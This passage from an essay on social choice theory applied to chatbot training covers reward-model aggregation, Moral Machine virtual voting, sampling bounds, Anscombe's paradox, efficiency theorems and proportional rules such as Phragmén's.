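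This approach requires control over the data. Trainers need to equalize the lengths by rescaling, because unanimity can fail when lengths vary, even if the directions are uniform. Covering the directions is much harder, because an embedding may have thousands of dimensions and the responses a model writes won't spread evenly through them. Majority consistency still fails, although Hollender and Kraiczy question whether anyone should want it here. If 51 per cent of voters share one set of weights and 49 per cent share another, majority consistency makes the model adopt the first set entirely, and a swing of two points would make it adopt the second.

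*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines what happens when trainers change the features themselves. It proves that a reward model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts votes than the best possible forecast, is the sum of two parts. One part comes from distinctions between responses that the features miss. The other comes from preferences that the features capture but no single scale can represent, such as majority cycles.

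In the paper's example, two thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If the features can't tell the first response from the third, they hide the cycle, and the best model predicts an even split on every pair. If the features distinguish all three, the best model still predicts even splits, because it can't do better on a cycle. The total loss is the same in both cases, but it comes from the features in the first and from the cycle in the second.

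The paper also reports experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the number of feature dimensions rose, the first kind of loss fell and the second grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. This is weaker evidence against rich features than it seems. A model can ignore extra features, so with unlimited data and freely chosen scores, adding them can't raise its best total loss. Any increase must come from how the scores are fitted or from limits on which scores are allowed. The more useful lesson is that coarse features can hide a majority cycle without resolving it, which leaves whoever designs the features to settle a disagreement among the voters.

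### A vote among models of the voters

The second approach combines the voters at a later stage. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) applied it to a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit after its brakes fail. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged such dilemmas. It had collected 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.

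The system has four steps. People compare pairs of outcomes, described by features such as the number of victims and their age, gender, health and species. An algorithm learns a model of each voter from these choices. It then combines the models into one summary model. When the car faces a new dilemma, the system uses the summary model to infer how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues reserve this last step for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't determine the answer.

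In each voter's model, the value of outcome x varies randomly around an average, μ(x), which is a weighted sum of x's features. If the variation is normal with a variance of ½, the chance that the voter prefers x to y is Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is closely related to Bradley-Terry.

With linear models, one natural way to summarize the voters is to average their weights. The average always respects unanimity, because if a difference in features has a positive value for every voter, the average of those values is positive too. In the example with four responses, the average weights are ⅓ and 2⅔, which correctly put D above C. Unlike fitting one model to pooled votes, fitting a model to each voter and then averaging can't reverse a preference that everyone shares, provided the individual models are right.

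A drawback of averaging is that people who answer very consistently count for more, because a Thurstone-Mosteller model gives them large weights. The organizers can rescale everyone's weights to the same length without losing unanimity, but whether or not they do, they are deciding how much influence each voter should have.

### Swap-dominance

A car may face any of infinitely many outcomes, but only a few are possible at any moment, and these keep changing. The models must therefore give consistent rankings for every finite set of options. In particular, removing an option must not change how people rank the others.

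Noothigattu and colleagues also wanted to avoid choosing between voting rules, and they did this with a condition called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Suppose people build their rankings from the top, choosing each next option with a probability proportional to its strength, and that A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. This is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. It gives these shares:

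| A above B | Share | A and B swapped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | B, A, C | 1/4 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 | B, C, A | 1/12 |
| C, A, B | 1/10 | C, B, A | 1/15 |

Each share on the left is larger than its counterpart on the right, so A swap-dominates B. In any Plackett-Luce or Thurstone-Mosteller model, the option with the highest average value swap-dominates all the others. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this option wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalizes an option for gaining support. Plurality, Borda count and the Copeland rule all qualify. So the car only has to find the option with the highest average value, which takes almost no computation.

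The agreement between the rules comes from the summary model, which the system builds in its third step, before the vote, and not from the voters, although the paper presents it as a satisfying answer to which rule to use. Among the 23 voters whose majorities form a cycle, no answer swap-dominates any other, which is why Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs elected three different winners. The Bradley-Terry scores put C slightly ahead. If the organizers use those scores as a Plackett-Luce summary, C becomes the Condorcet winner and ranked pairs elects it, although the same rule elected B on the original ballots.

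*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) tests how much depends on the definition of dominance by replacing swap-dominance with a simpler definition, under which one option is better than another if a majority prefers it. The same option wins. The paper treats this as further justification for the choice, but in these models the option with the higher average value also wins the majority vote, so the agreement is another consequence of the summary. More usefully, the paper warns that such a system needs protection against people who lie about their preferences or vote several times, since anyone can visit a public website repeatedly.

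The organizers could instead skip the summary and use each voter's model to generate a ballot in every new case. This would preserve majority cycles and minority preferences, but the organizers would have to choose a voting rule after all. It would also take more computation, though a random sample of a few thousand modelled voters would usually give the same result as a million.

### How accurate must predicted ballots be?

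Virtual votes are only as accurate as the models of the voters. The Moral Machine's visitors made an average of 14 comparisons each, too few to estimate one person's weights precisely on more than a handful of features. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that reduce the problem by assuming that people's reward functions vary in only a few ways. These methods use data from all users to identify those ways, and then need only a handful of choices from each new user to estimate that person's reward function.

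A language model can instead predict a person's ballot from what they have written. In the abortion study behind generative social choice, GPT-4o ordered 86.7 per cent of pairs correctly, and newer models can probably do better. But it was making predictions about a topic on which people had just explained their views at length. A person's views on abortion are much less useful for predicting how they would judge an eviction letter.

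A model that predicts individual votes with high accuracy can still predict the wrong winner, but this is unlikely if it is equally accurate for voters on both sides. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer response A to response B, and a model correctly predicts 86.7 per cent of the votes on each side. It would predict that 57 per cent vote for A. The errors shrink the majority but can't reverse it in a large electorate, because they mostly cancel out.

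Now suppose the model misreads a quarter of A's supporters and none of B's. Its accuracy is 85 per cent, almost the same as before, but A's predicted vote falls to 45 per cent and B wins. Adding more voters doesn't help, because the errors all take votes from A. One-sided errors are a danger when a single language model predicts everybody's ballot, because it may misunderstand many members of a group in the same way. Organizers who want to rely on predicted votes should therefore measure accuracy separately for the supporters of each option.

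How often people choose an option is also a poor measure of how much they value it. Noothigattu and colleagues discuss a kidney exchange system that learned weights for eight types of patient from 289 people's choices, then used the weights to break ties between possible sets of transplants. They object that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, that doesn't mean society values the young patient's transplant nine times as much. A virtual vote avoids this mistake if it counts only which option each person prefers, but it then ignores how strongly people feel.

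### When does a sample of votes represent everyone?

Both approaches rely on a sample of people who have judged a sample of prompts. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats the two kinds of sampling together. The model has a population of voters and a possibly infinite set of issues, each with the same number of possible outcomes. Each observation pairs a random issue with one random person's ranking of its outcomes. The mechanism must use these observations to choose from a restricted set of candidates, each of which specifies a decision on every issue. For a chatbot, an issue could be a prompt with two responses, and the candidates would be the policies the chatbot can learn.

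When every issue has two outcomes, the natural rule is to pick the candidate that agrees with the most votes in the sample. Qiu measures a candidate's utility by how often it agrees with a random person on a random issue, and proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population, provided the number of votes is at least

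(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, and V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the candidates, which is the size of the largest set of issues on which the candidates include every possible combination of answers. The winning candidate is then within 2ε of the best candidate.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of people or issues. For linear rewards, V equals the number of features, so with 1,000 features and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 5 million votes, multiplied by the unknown constant. The Moral Machine collected more than 15 million votes. But if the candidates could combine answers to all issues freely, V would be infinite and no number of votes would be enough. Votes on old prompts carry information about new ones only because the model can't answer every prompt independently, and this restriction also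 makes failures of unanimity possible.

Qiu's rule is the linear Kemeny rule when each issue is a pair of responses, all pairs are equally common and the candidates are linear rewards. The linear Kemeny rule can reverse a unanimous preference. This does not contradict the bound, which concerns averages. Suppose everyone agrees on every issue and some candidate always sides with them. The winning candidate then agrees with every vote in the sample, but with ε at 0.05 it may still go against unanimous opinion on 5 per cent of new issues. Those could be questions about overdoses, where wrong answers can do serious harm even if the average is high.

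The bound also assumes that new issues come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Qiu calls this the saliency distribution and uses it to represent both an issue's importance and its chance of being sampled. These can differ in practice, since trainers choose prompts for convenience and users ask about whatever they like. A random vote on an issue is also informative only if the voter understood the case, so collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem of hidden context.

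For issues with more than two outcomes, Qiu proves a similar bound for rules that score how well each candidate's rankings match the voters' rankings. But the general version requires a finite number of issues, and the number of votes needed grows in proportion to the number of issues. Without further assumptions about how issues are related, the bound is almost no help with prompts outside the sample.

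### Arrow's theorem on sampled issues

Qiu also shows that sampling doesn't remove the conflict between Arrow's conditions. With three or more outcomes per issue and every combination of rankings available, no mechanism can satisfy three conditions with near certainty as the sample grows:

- If two candidates differ only in the order of two outcomes on one issue, and everyone prefers the same order, the mechanism must not choose the candidate with the other one.
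- The mechanism's ranking of two outcomes must depend only on the population's preferences between those two.
- Unless the population is exactly split between two outcomes, the mechanism must settle on one order for them.

There is no separate condition against dictators because the mechanism treats voters as interchangeable and can't single one out. Qiu proves the result by dividing the population into an odd number of equal blocs whose members share one ranking. The third condition makes the outcome certain in the limit, which reduces the problem to Arrow's original one, with one voter per bloc.

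The first condition is much weaker than the usual unanimity requirement, because it applies only when the better candidate is available. The reward model in the four-response example still fails it. When the issue is how to rank all four responses, the orders A, B, D, C and A, B, C, D are both available and differ only in how they rank C and D. Everyone prefers D to C, yet training selects A, B, C, D.

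A stronger theorem covers cases where only some candidates are available, such as the policies a neural network can learn. Qiu calls an order of two outcomes privileged if swapping the two in any available candidate that has the opposite order, and changing nothing else, produces another available candidate. If the privileged orders on any issue form a cycle of three or more outcomes, the three conditions conflict again, even though the second and third now apply only to pairs that are privileged in both directions.

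Qiu illustrates this with a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for three defendants. One stole $5,000 and another stole $50,000, and the jury refuses to treat the smaller theft more harshly. It can always make the first thief's sentence more lenient without breaking this rule, but not always more severe, so the privileged orders for that defendant run in one direction, toward leniency. The third defendant faces an unrelated fraud charge, and the jury can rank his outcomes in any order without affecting the other two cases. All orders are therefore privileged, and because they form cycles, the impossibility applies.

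The converse is only partly settled. For every pattern of privileged orders without such a cycle, Qiu constructs at least one set of candidates and a mechanism that satisfies all three conditions, but it is not known whether every set of candidates with that pattern has such a mechanism. A chatbot that can rank three responses to one prompt in any order, without changing its behaviour elsewhere, faces the same conflict as the jury in the fraud case. Avoiding this conflict would take some restriction on how the chatbot ranks those responses, such as a requirement to treat similar prompts alike.

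## Do sound decisions on each prompt add up to behaviour people would choose?

Every method so far uses real or predicted votes on individual prompts to choose a response. But people are affected by a chatbot's whole policy, which can be unpopular even if each response in it is popular. Referendums have the same problem. If a ballot paper has separate questions about a school, a road and a tax, the majority's answers can add up to a result that most voters dislike.

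### A majority that usually loses

Suppose five people vote on three prompts, where + means that the chatbot should answer and − means that it should decline:

| Voter | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | − | 1 |
| 2 | − | + | − | 1 |
| 3 | − | − | + | 1 |
| 4 | + | + | + | 3 |
| 5 | + | + | + | 3 |
| Majority | + | + | + | |

The vote on each prompt is three to two for answering, so the chatbot answers all three. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three prompts. If they judge a policy by how many prompts it handles the way they want, they will prefer that the chatbot always decline, and that policy beats the prompt-by-prompt majority decisions by three votes to two.

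This is called Anscombe's paradox. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, treat it as the extreme case of Ostrogorski's paradox. Ostrogorski's paradox occurs when the majority's decisions lose to some other policy, and in the extreme case that policy is their exact opposite.

The majority's decisions still produce nine wins out of a possible 15, and the opposite policy produces only six. Voting prompt by prompt always maximises the total number of wins, because it maximises the number on each prompt. The problem is that the wins are unevenly distributed, with voters 4 and 5 getting six of the nine. This result is acceptable to someone who cares only about the total, but not to someone who thinks a policy needs the consent of most people.

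Changing one decision is enough to win that consent. If the chatbot declines prompt 3, voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 each get their way on two prompts, so four of the five voters support the policy. In *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) prove that for any number of prompts t, some policy has at least as many supporters as opponents and overrules the majority on at most (t − 1)/2 prompts, rounded down. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding such a policy.

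That can still mean overruling the majority almost half the time. Suppose 201 people vote on 101 prompts. A hundred of them want an answer to every prompt, and each of the other 101 wants an answer to just one prompt, different for each person. Every prompt then has a majority of 101 to 100 for answering. But any policy that answers more than 51 prompts loses by 101 to 100, so the chatbot has to overrule the majority on at least 50. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) gives examples of this kind and first measured how much a result must change to avoid the paradox. Checking whether fewer changes would be enough in a particular case is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly on every large problem.

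### How often does this happen?

In *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe*, Mbih and Valeu (2016) calculated how common the paradoxes are if every way of dividing the voters among the possible ballots is equally likely. With three issues and a large electorate, Anscombe's paradox occurs in 3.1 per cent of cases. In simulations with 99 voters, the figure fell to 1.8 per cent with five issues, 0.8 per cent with seven and 0.16 per cent with eleven.

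Estimates for Ostrogorski's paradox vary much more because its definition varies. Mbih and Valeu compare two rules for deciding whether a platform passes. Under the first, it passes if most people agree with most of it, and under the second, it passes if it has a majority on most issues. With three issues, the two rules disagree 17.2 per cent of the time. Gehrlein and Merlin (2021), in *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, study a strict version, in which the side that wins every issue loses the overall vote. They estimate its probability at below 2 per cent with three issues and close to zero with four, and conclude that a large electorate is very unlikely ever to see it.

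A chatbot's critics can object to just part of its policy, though. A hundred prompts contain 161,700 sets of three. If each set had a 3.1 per cent chance of Anscombe's paradox, then in about 5,000 sets, on average, most people would rather reverse all three decisions than keep them. A policy that reversed only the decisions in any one of these sets would beat the majority's decisions. So with many prompts, the majority's policy will probably lose to some rival, even if it easily beats its exact opposite.

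Baharav and colleagues prove that checking whether any rival wins is computationally hard. They suggest that this offers some protection, since a critic may not find a winning rival. The protection is small in this case, because a computer can check every set of three prompts in seconds.

Someone who controls which issues go together can do far more damage. In *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023) formed 1,000 imaginary committees of 31 people from a 2020 survey of American voters. They tried every way of dividing 11 political issues into odd-sized bundles, and the committee had to accept or reject each bundle as a whole. In every committee, some division made the majority lose on more issues than it won. It usually lost on seven or eight, and in one committee it lost on ten.

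The researchers had excluded everyone who was neutral on any of the issues, and the manipulator needs to know how everyone will vote. A company that keeps its annotators' votes would have this information and could choose which prompts to combine into one guideline. Even without manipulation, one yes-or-no vote on a bundle of 100 issues yields only about 8 per cent of the net satisfaction that 100 separate votes would, according to the researchers' formula for random opinions.

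Anscombe's paradox, in which more than half of the voters lose on more than half of the prompts, cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote across prompts. The paradox requires more than a quarter of all votes to be on the losing side, but at most a quarter of votes lose when majorities are that large.

Annotators come close to this threshold. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) quotes a survey of RLHF research that found agreement rates of 63 to 77 per cent, mostly between pairs of annotators. If two randomly chosen people agree on 77 per cent of prompts, the average majority must be at least 77 per cent, which is enough to rule out the paradox. If they agree on 63 per cent, the average majority could be anywhere from 63 to 75.5 per cent, so the paradox is possible. Even the higher figure rules it out only for the policy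 as a whole. The paradox is ruled out for every set of prompts if each prompt has a majority of at least three quarters and everyone gives the prompts the same relative importance.

### Combinations that nobody asked for

Suppose three people vote on whether a model should answer or refuse each of three prompts. With 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal, their ballots are 110, 101 and 011. Each prompt gets two votes for an answer, so the result is 111, which nobody voted for. *The paradox of multiple elections* describes the general case, in which the winning combination can even have fewer votes than any other. On one real California ballot, no voter was on the winning side of every proposition.

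*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) distinguishes two ways of extending plurality voting to several issues. One takes the most popular position on each issue, and the other takes the most popular complete ballot. The second never produces a combination that nobody wanted, but in this example it gives a three-way tie. With thousands of prompts, hardly any two people would submit the same ballot.

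A result that nobody chose isn't always a problem. If the prompts are unrelated and equally important, 111 gives each voter their preferred outcome on two of the three prompts, while 110 would give one voter their preferred outcome on all three and the others on only one each.

The combination matters more if the prompts ask for a stranger's workplace, working hours and route home. Each of the three voters may think that any two of these facts are harmless but that all three together would help a stalker. If each voter therefore allows a different two, every fact gets two votes in favour and the chatbot reveals all three.

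In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) works out when majority voting can break a restriction that every ballot satisfies. This can't happen if each condition in the restriction involves at most two yes-or-no decisions. For example, suppose no voter approves both prompt 1 and prompt 2. If each had a majority, the two majorities would have to overlap, so some voter would have approved both. Three majorities need not have anyone in common, which is why the ban on revealing all three facts fails. Grandi shows that the same problem causes Condorcet's cycles and the discursive dilemma, in which a court's majority views on separate questions contradict its majority verdict.

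This result assumes that every voter respects the restriction. Suppose 100 people vote on whether a chatbot should write satire about party A and about party B:

| People | What they want | Vote on satire of A | Vote on satire of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Only party B mocked | No | Yes |
| 20 | Only party A mocked | Yes | No |
| 25 | Equal treatment, preferably both mocked | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | Equal treatment, preferably neither mocked | No | No |

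Voters reject satire of party A by 55 to 45 and approve satire of party B by the same margin, so the chatbot mocks only B. Of these 100 voters, 50 care most about equal treatment and another 20 want the chatbot to mock only A. All 70 would rather it mocked both parties, or neither, than only B.

People who want equal treatment have no good way to vote. They want the chatbot to mock both A and B or neither, but they can only vote yes or no on each. Their preferences aren't separable, meaning that what they want on one prompt depends on what happens on another.

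Without separability, prompt-by-prompt voting can select the combination that every voter ranks last. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) gives an example with two decisions and three options, A, B and C, for each. Four groups of voters, equal in size, have the favourite combinations AA, AC, CB and BB. A gets the most votes on the first decision and B on the second, so the result is AB, which all four groups may rank last.

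Jones and colleagues cite evidence that people's preferences are separable more often than not, even on related political issues. But Benoît and Kornhauser (1999), in *On the separability of assembly preferences*, found that when voters care about the members of an assembly because of the laws it will pass, their preferences are separable only under very restrictive conditions. Both findings could apply to chatbots. A person who asks for a soup recipe probably doesn't care how the chatbot answers questions about tax, but somebody who worries about a chatbot's political bias is worrying about a pattern across many answers, which can't be seen in any one of them.

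### Only a dictatorship is efficient

The problem can remain even when preferences are separable. If the ballots are again 110, 101 and 011 but the prompts are unrelated, the result is 111, with each prompt decided two to one, and each voter loses on exactly one prompt. If each voter cares more about that prompt than about the other two together, all three prefer 000 to 111.

An outcome is efficient if there is no other that everyone prefers. In *Only a dictatorship is efficient* (2010), the published version of their paper, Benoît and Kornhauser show that hardly any method of voting on decisions separately can guarantee this. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

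- People rank all the complete outcomes without ties, and their preferences are separable. Any such preferences may occur.
- Each decision has at least two options.
- There are at least three decisions, or there are two and at least one of them has three or more options.
- The rule makes each decision using only people's rankings of the options for that decision.

In that case, the only rule that always gives an efficient outcome is a dictatorship, in which the same person's first choice wins on every decision. Using different voting rules for different decisions doesn't help, and neither does giving some people more votes.

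The proof is fairly short when each prompt has two responses, + and −. We put the voters in any order. They all start out wanting − on a prompt, then switch to + one at a time in that order. An efficient rule must follow a unanimous vote, so the result changes from − to + at some point. The pivotal voter is the one whose switch first changes the result.

Suppose the pivotal voter comes earlier in the order for prompt 1 than for prompt 2. Then at some stage, one group wants + on both prompts and everyone else wants − on both, but the results are + on prompt 1 and − on prompt 2. If the group that wants + cares more about prompt 2 and everyone else cares more about prompt 1, every voter would prefer to swap the two results. An efficient rule must therefore have the same pivotal voter, k, on every prompt.

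Now suppose k sometimes loses, say on prompt 3. On prompt 1, let only the voters before k want +. The result is −, so they lose. On prompt 2, let k want + as well. The result is +, so the voters after k lose. If each voter cares more about that loss than about the other two prompts together, everyone would rather reverse all three results. So k can never lose.

With only two prompts and two responses to each, majority voting by an odd number of voters never produces an outcome that every voter would trade for the same alternative. The two majorities share at least one voter, who gets their preferred response to both prompts and so doesn't prefer any other outcome.

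Benoît and Kornhauser concede that inefficiency in this strict sense is unlikely in a large election, because almost every outcome will be somebody's favourite. But they argue that there is little reason to expect a good result from a method that doesn't guarantee efficiency. In another of their examples, voters have separable preferences and face two decisions with three options each. Plurality voting chooses a combination that every voter ranks seventh out of nine, even though another combination is in every voter's top four.

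Rules that use complete ballots can escape the theorem. For instance, choosing the most common ballot is always efficient, because that ballot is somebody's favourite. But if every ballot is different, this rule imposes one person's ballot on everyone else.

A more useful way to avoid this problem is to find out how much each prompt matters to people. If everyone gives the prompts the same relative weights and each prompt has two responses, majority voting is efficient. It gives the highest possible weighted number of wins, and any outcome that everyone preferred would have to give a higher one, so no such outcome exists.

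Baharav and colleagues show that most of the guarantee about repairs also holds when voters share the same weights. In that case, some policy always has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the majority on prompts that carry more than half of the total weight. This guarantee fails if people have their own weights. Even with only two sets of priorities among the voters, every policy with enough support can be arbitrarily far from the majority's decisions. The three-quarters rule still holds, as long as each vote in a majority is weighted by how much the voter cares about the prompt.

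Annotators' comparisons don't usually record how much each choice matters. A person who chooses between two birthday poems and then between two answers about chest pain casts one vote on each.

### Before or after the context is known

Suppose we do know how much everyone cares. Decisions that seem fair in each context can still add up to a policy that nobody wants. Ann and Bo use the same chatbot, which is equally likely to face either of two contexts. In each, it can give a sharp answer or a compromise:

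| | First context | Second context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp answer | Ann 10, Bo 0 | Ann 0, Bo 10 | 5 each |
| Compromise | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |

The maximin rule chooses whatever is best for the person who is worst off. It picks the compromise when applied in each context, because the worst-off person gets 4 instead of 0. But applied to the whole policy before anyone knows the context, it picks the sharp answers, because 5 is better than 4. Ann and Bo would both agree to the sharp answers in advance, so applying maximin prompt by prompt gives them both a policy they like less.

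Adding up their utilities selects the sharp answer at both times, because its total is 10 and the compromise's is 8, in each context and on average.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that only utilitarian rules have this advantage. In his model, a problem S is the set of all combinations of utilities that a group can reach. The set is convex, which allows for random choices, and comprehensive, which means that the group can always make people worse off. A rule F picks one combination, F(S), from each problem.

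If problems S and T are equally likely, a group that plans in advance chooses from ½S + ½T, which contains every average of a point in S and a point in T. Timing makes no difference if

F(½S + ½T) = ½F(S) + ½F(T),

and likewise for other probabilities. Myerson calls this condition linearity. Any rule that satisfies it and Pareto optimality must maximize a sum of utilities, in which some people may have more weight than others.

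Myerson also considers a weaker condition, concavity, which replaces the equals sign with "at least as good for everyone as", so planning in advance may help people but can't hurt them. The only rules that satisfy concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives are utilitarian or egalitarian. Independence here means that removing options the rule didn't choose leaves its choice unchanged. Maximin satisfies concavity in the example, because planning ahead raises both people from 4 to 5.

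Adding utilities requires someone to decide that Ann's 10 and Bo's 10 are worth the same, and the votes that trainers collect can't establish this. If people report their own figures, Ann can get her way by claiming 100 instead of 10. The sum also ignores who benefits. If the sharp answer gave Ann 10 and Bo 0 in both contexts, adding utilities would still choose it every time, and Bo would get nothing. Maximin would choose the compromise, whether the group applied it in advance or in each context.

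A group can judge a policy in advance or one context at a time, which economists call the ex ante and ex post points of view. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that even the principle of respecting unanimous preferences has a version for each. Choosing between the two is difficult for individuals as well as groups. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) study people who reverse their choices when they move from one point of view to the other.

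For a chatbot, the answer should depend on who meets which contexts. If Ann and Bo both meet the two contexts every week, each will get about 5 on average, and the case for judging the policy in advance is strong. If the context is a medical emergency that happens once, one of them gets 10 and the other gets 0, with no later chance to even things out. And if Bo only ever meets the first context, his average of 5 across both contexts doesn't describe what he will get.

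### Taking turns

Proportional rules protect people who would otherwise lose every time, by giving each group a share of the decisions that matches its size. Majority voting and adding utilities don't offer this protection. In Peters's example, 60 per cent of raters dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them. If each prompt has its own vote, the majority always wins and the chatbot never uses an emoji. The juries that Conitzer and colleagues proposed would produce the same result, because each jury ranks the responses to one prompt without considering other prompts. A proportional rule treats each prompt as a round and takes into account who won earlier rounds, so it selects emojis on about 40 per cent of prompts.

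The Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed one such rule for parliamentary elections in 1894. Each decision adds one unit of load, which the supporters of the chosen option share. The rule chooses the option that would leave its supporters with the lowest total load each, counting earlier decisions, and divides the new unit so that their totals are equal.

Suppose three people dislike emojis and two like them. A win adds 1/3 to each person's total if the three win, or 1/2 if the two win, so the three win the first round. A second win would raise their totals to 2/3, while a first win would raise the other side's totals to only 1/2, so the two win the second round. The three win the third round. The fourth is a tie because either side would reach a total of 1, and whichever side loses it wins the fifth. After five rounds, the three have won three times and the two have won twice.

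Peters and two co-authors proved a general guarantee for this rule. If a group of 30 per cent of voters has at least one option in every round that all its members approve, at least 30 per cent of the decisions will each have the approval of at least one member. Groups that agree in only some rounds get a weaker guarantee.

However, Phragmén's rule doesn't prevent Anscombe's paradox. For the five voters at the start of this section, it chooses + on all three prompts, no matter how many times those prompts are repeated. The rule protects minorities whose members agree with each other. Voters 1, 2 and 3 are a majority, but any two of them agree on only one prompt in three, so they never form a group entitled to a share of the decisions.

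In virtual votes on the Moral Machine data, similar to those of Noothigattu and colleagues, proportional rules produced decisions that reflected several points of view, while Borda-style rules followed the majority. Training a single model on everyone's answers also led to more majoritarian decisions. Peters calls this evidence preliminary.

To use such a rule in RLHF, trainers would have to record which annotator made each judgement, so that they could track each person's wins and losses across prompts. Peters also warns that proportionality might be lost during training. Suppose a proportional rule favours emojis on 40 per cent of the training prompts, in no particular pattern. The reward model can't distinguish those prompts from the rest, so it learns a 60–40 split and scores plain responses about 0.41 higher on every prompt.

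The next stage of training can widen this gap, depending on b, the multiplier on the scores. If the original model used emojis half the time, the trained model will use them 40 per cent of the time when b is 1, but less than 2 per cent of the time when b is 10. At the higher value, the minority no longer gets its share, even though the votes were proportional.

A similar loss could occur within a single response. Peters considers letting several language models vote on each token, one of which is instructed to add as many emojis as possible. If that model loses the first few hundred votes, it may start voting with the majority because an emoji would look out of place in the plain text so far.

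Minorities can keep their share if the turns depend on something the reward model can detect. For example, the chatbot could use emojis only in casual conversation. This might even suit the majority, who may not mind emojis much in a chat about holidays.

More serious disagreements are harder to settle by taking turns. Suppose 40 per cent of people think that a chatbot should refuse to write eviction letters for landlords. If the two sides take turns, the chatbot will refuse two landlords in every five even if their cases are identical, which is as arbitrary as a lottery over answers. Taking turns works even worse in the satire example, because alternating between the two parties' supporters would produce the one-sided answers that half of the voters wanted to avoid. Peters raises the related difficulty that annotators' votes mix matters of taste with judgements about which answer is correct.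 A minority shouldn't get a turn when it is wrong about a fact, such as the dose of a drug.

The sides could take turns by kind of question instead of by individual prompt. The chatbot would then treat all landlords alike, and a group that lost on eviction letters would have a stronger claim on some other subject. But someone would have to decide how to divide questions into kinds and how much each kind counts. If emojis and eviction letters count equally, a group that loses on eviction letters but wins on emojis would be counted as having had its fair share.

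## Can people vote on a whole policy?

A policy specifies what a chatbot does in every context, so people can all vote on the same policies even if no two of them type the same prompt. Someone who wants the chatbot to mock both parties or neither can rank the even-handed policies above the one-sided ones. The difficulty is that there are so many policies, more than a million even with only 20 prompts and two possible responses to each.

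### Volume instead of rank

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) shows how to apply ordinary voting rules to policies without listing them. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time, which has states, actions and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. These are the same for every voter, but each voter i has a separate reward function, Rᵢ(s, a), which gives the value of taking action a in state s. For a chatbot, the states would be contexts and the actions would be responses.

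Every policy produces a long-run frequency, d(s, a), with which the system is in state s and takes action a. The value of the policy to voter i is then a weighted sum:

Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a), summing over every state and action.

A set of frequencies is possible if none are negative, they add up to one, and the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible sets of frequencies form a flat-sided shape called the occupancy polytope. Each point in it represents a policy, which may choose its actions at random.

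A voter can't number infinitely many policies from best to worst, but we can still measure what share of them are no better for that voter than a given policy. Alamdari and colleagues measure this share as a fraction of the polytope's volume. A policy's Borda score is the sum of its shares over all voters. In approval voting, a voter approves every policy whose share for that voter is at least some threshold α.

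Adding up the reward functions is simpler, but the result depends on their scales. If one voter's rewards doubled, that voter would still behave the same way and the shares would not change, but the sum could favour a different policy.

The five voters from the example of Anscombe's paradox illustrate this. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each want an answer to only one of three prompts, a different one for each voter, while voters 4 and 5 want answers to all three. If the prompts are equally common and people care only about how many prompts they win, the polytope is equivalent to a cube. For each voter, the policies that give one win or less on average fill a sixth of its volume, those that give 1.5 or less fill half, and those that give two or less fill five sixths.

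| Policy | Average wins for voters 1 to 5 | Borda score | Approvals (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all three | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2.50 | 2 |
| Decline all three | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2.50 | 3 |
| Answer prompts 1 and 2, decline 3 | 2, 2, 0, 2, 2 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Answer each prompt half the time | 1.5 each | 2.50 | 0 |

Voting prompt by prompt selects the first policy, although three of the five voters prefer its opposite. Borda count and approval voting both select the compromise in the third row (or an equivalent one that declines a different prompt), which suits four of the five. But if the approval threshold α is 0.9, no policy gets more than two approvals, and only voters 4 and 5 can approve the same one. If the rule then breaks ties by total wins, the chatbot again answers all three prompts.

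This method does not help the people who want equal treatment for both parties, because it still assumes separable preferences even though people vote on the whole policy. The value of a policy is a sum over states, so what a voter gains from satire of party A can't depend on how the chatbot treats party B, unless the state includes a record of that treatment.

### A guarantee for every voter

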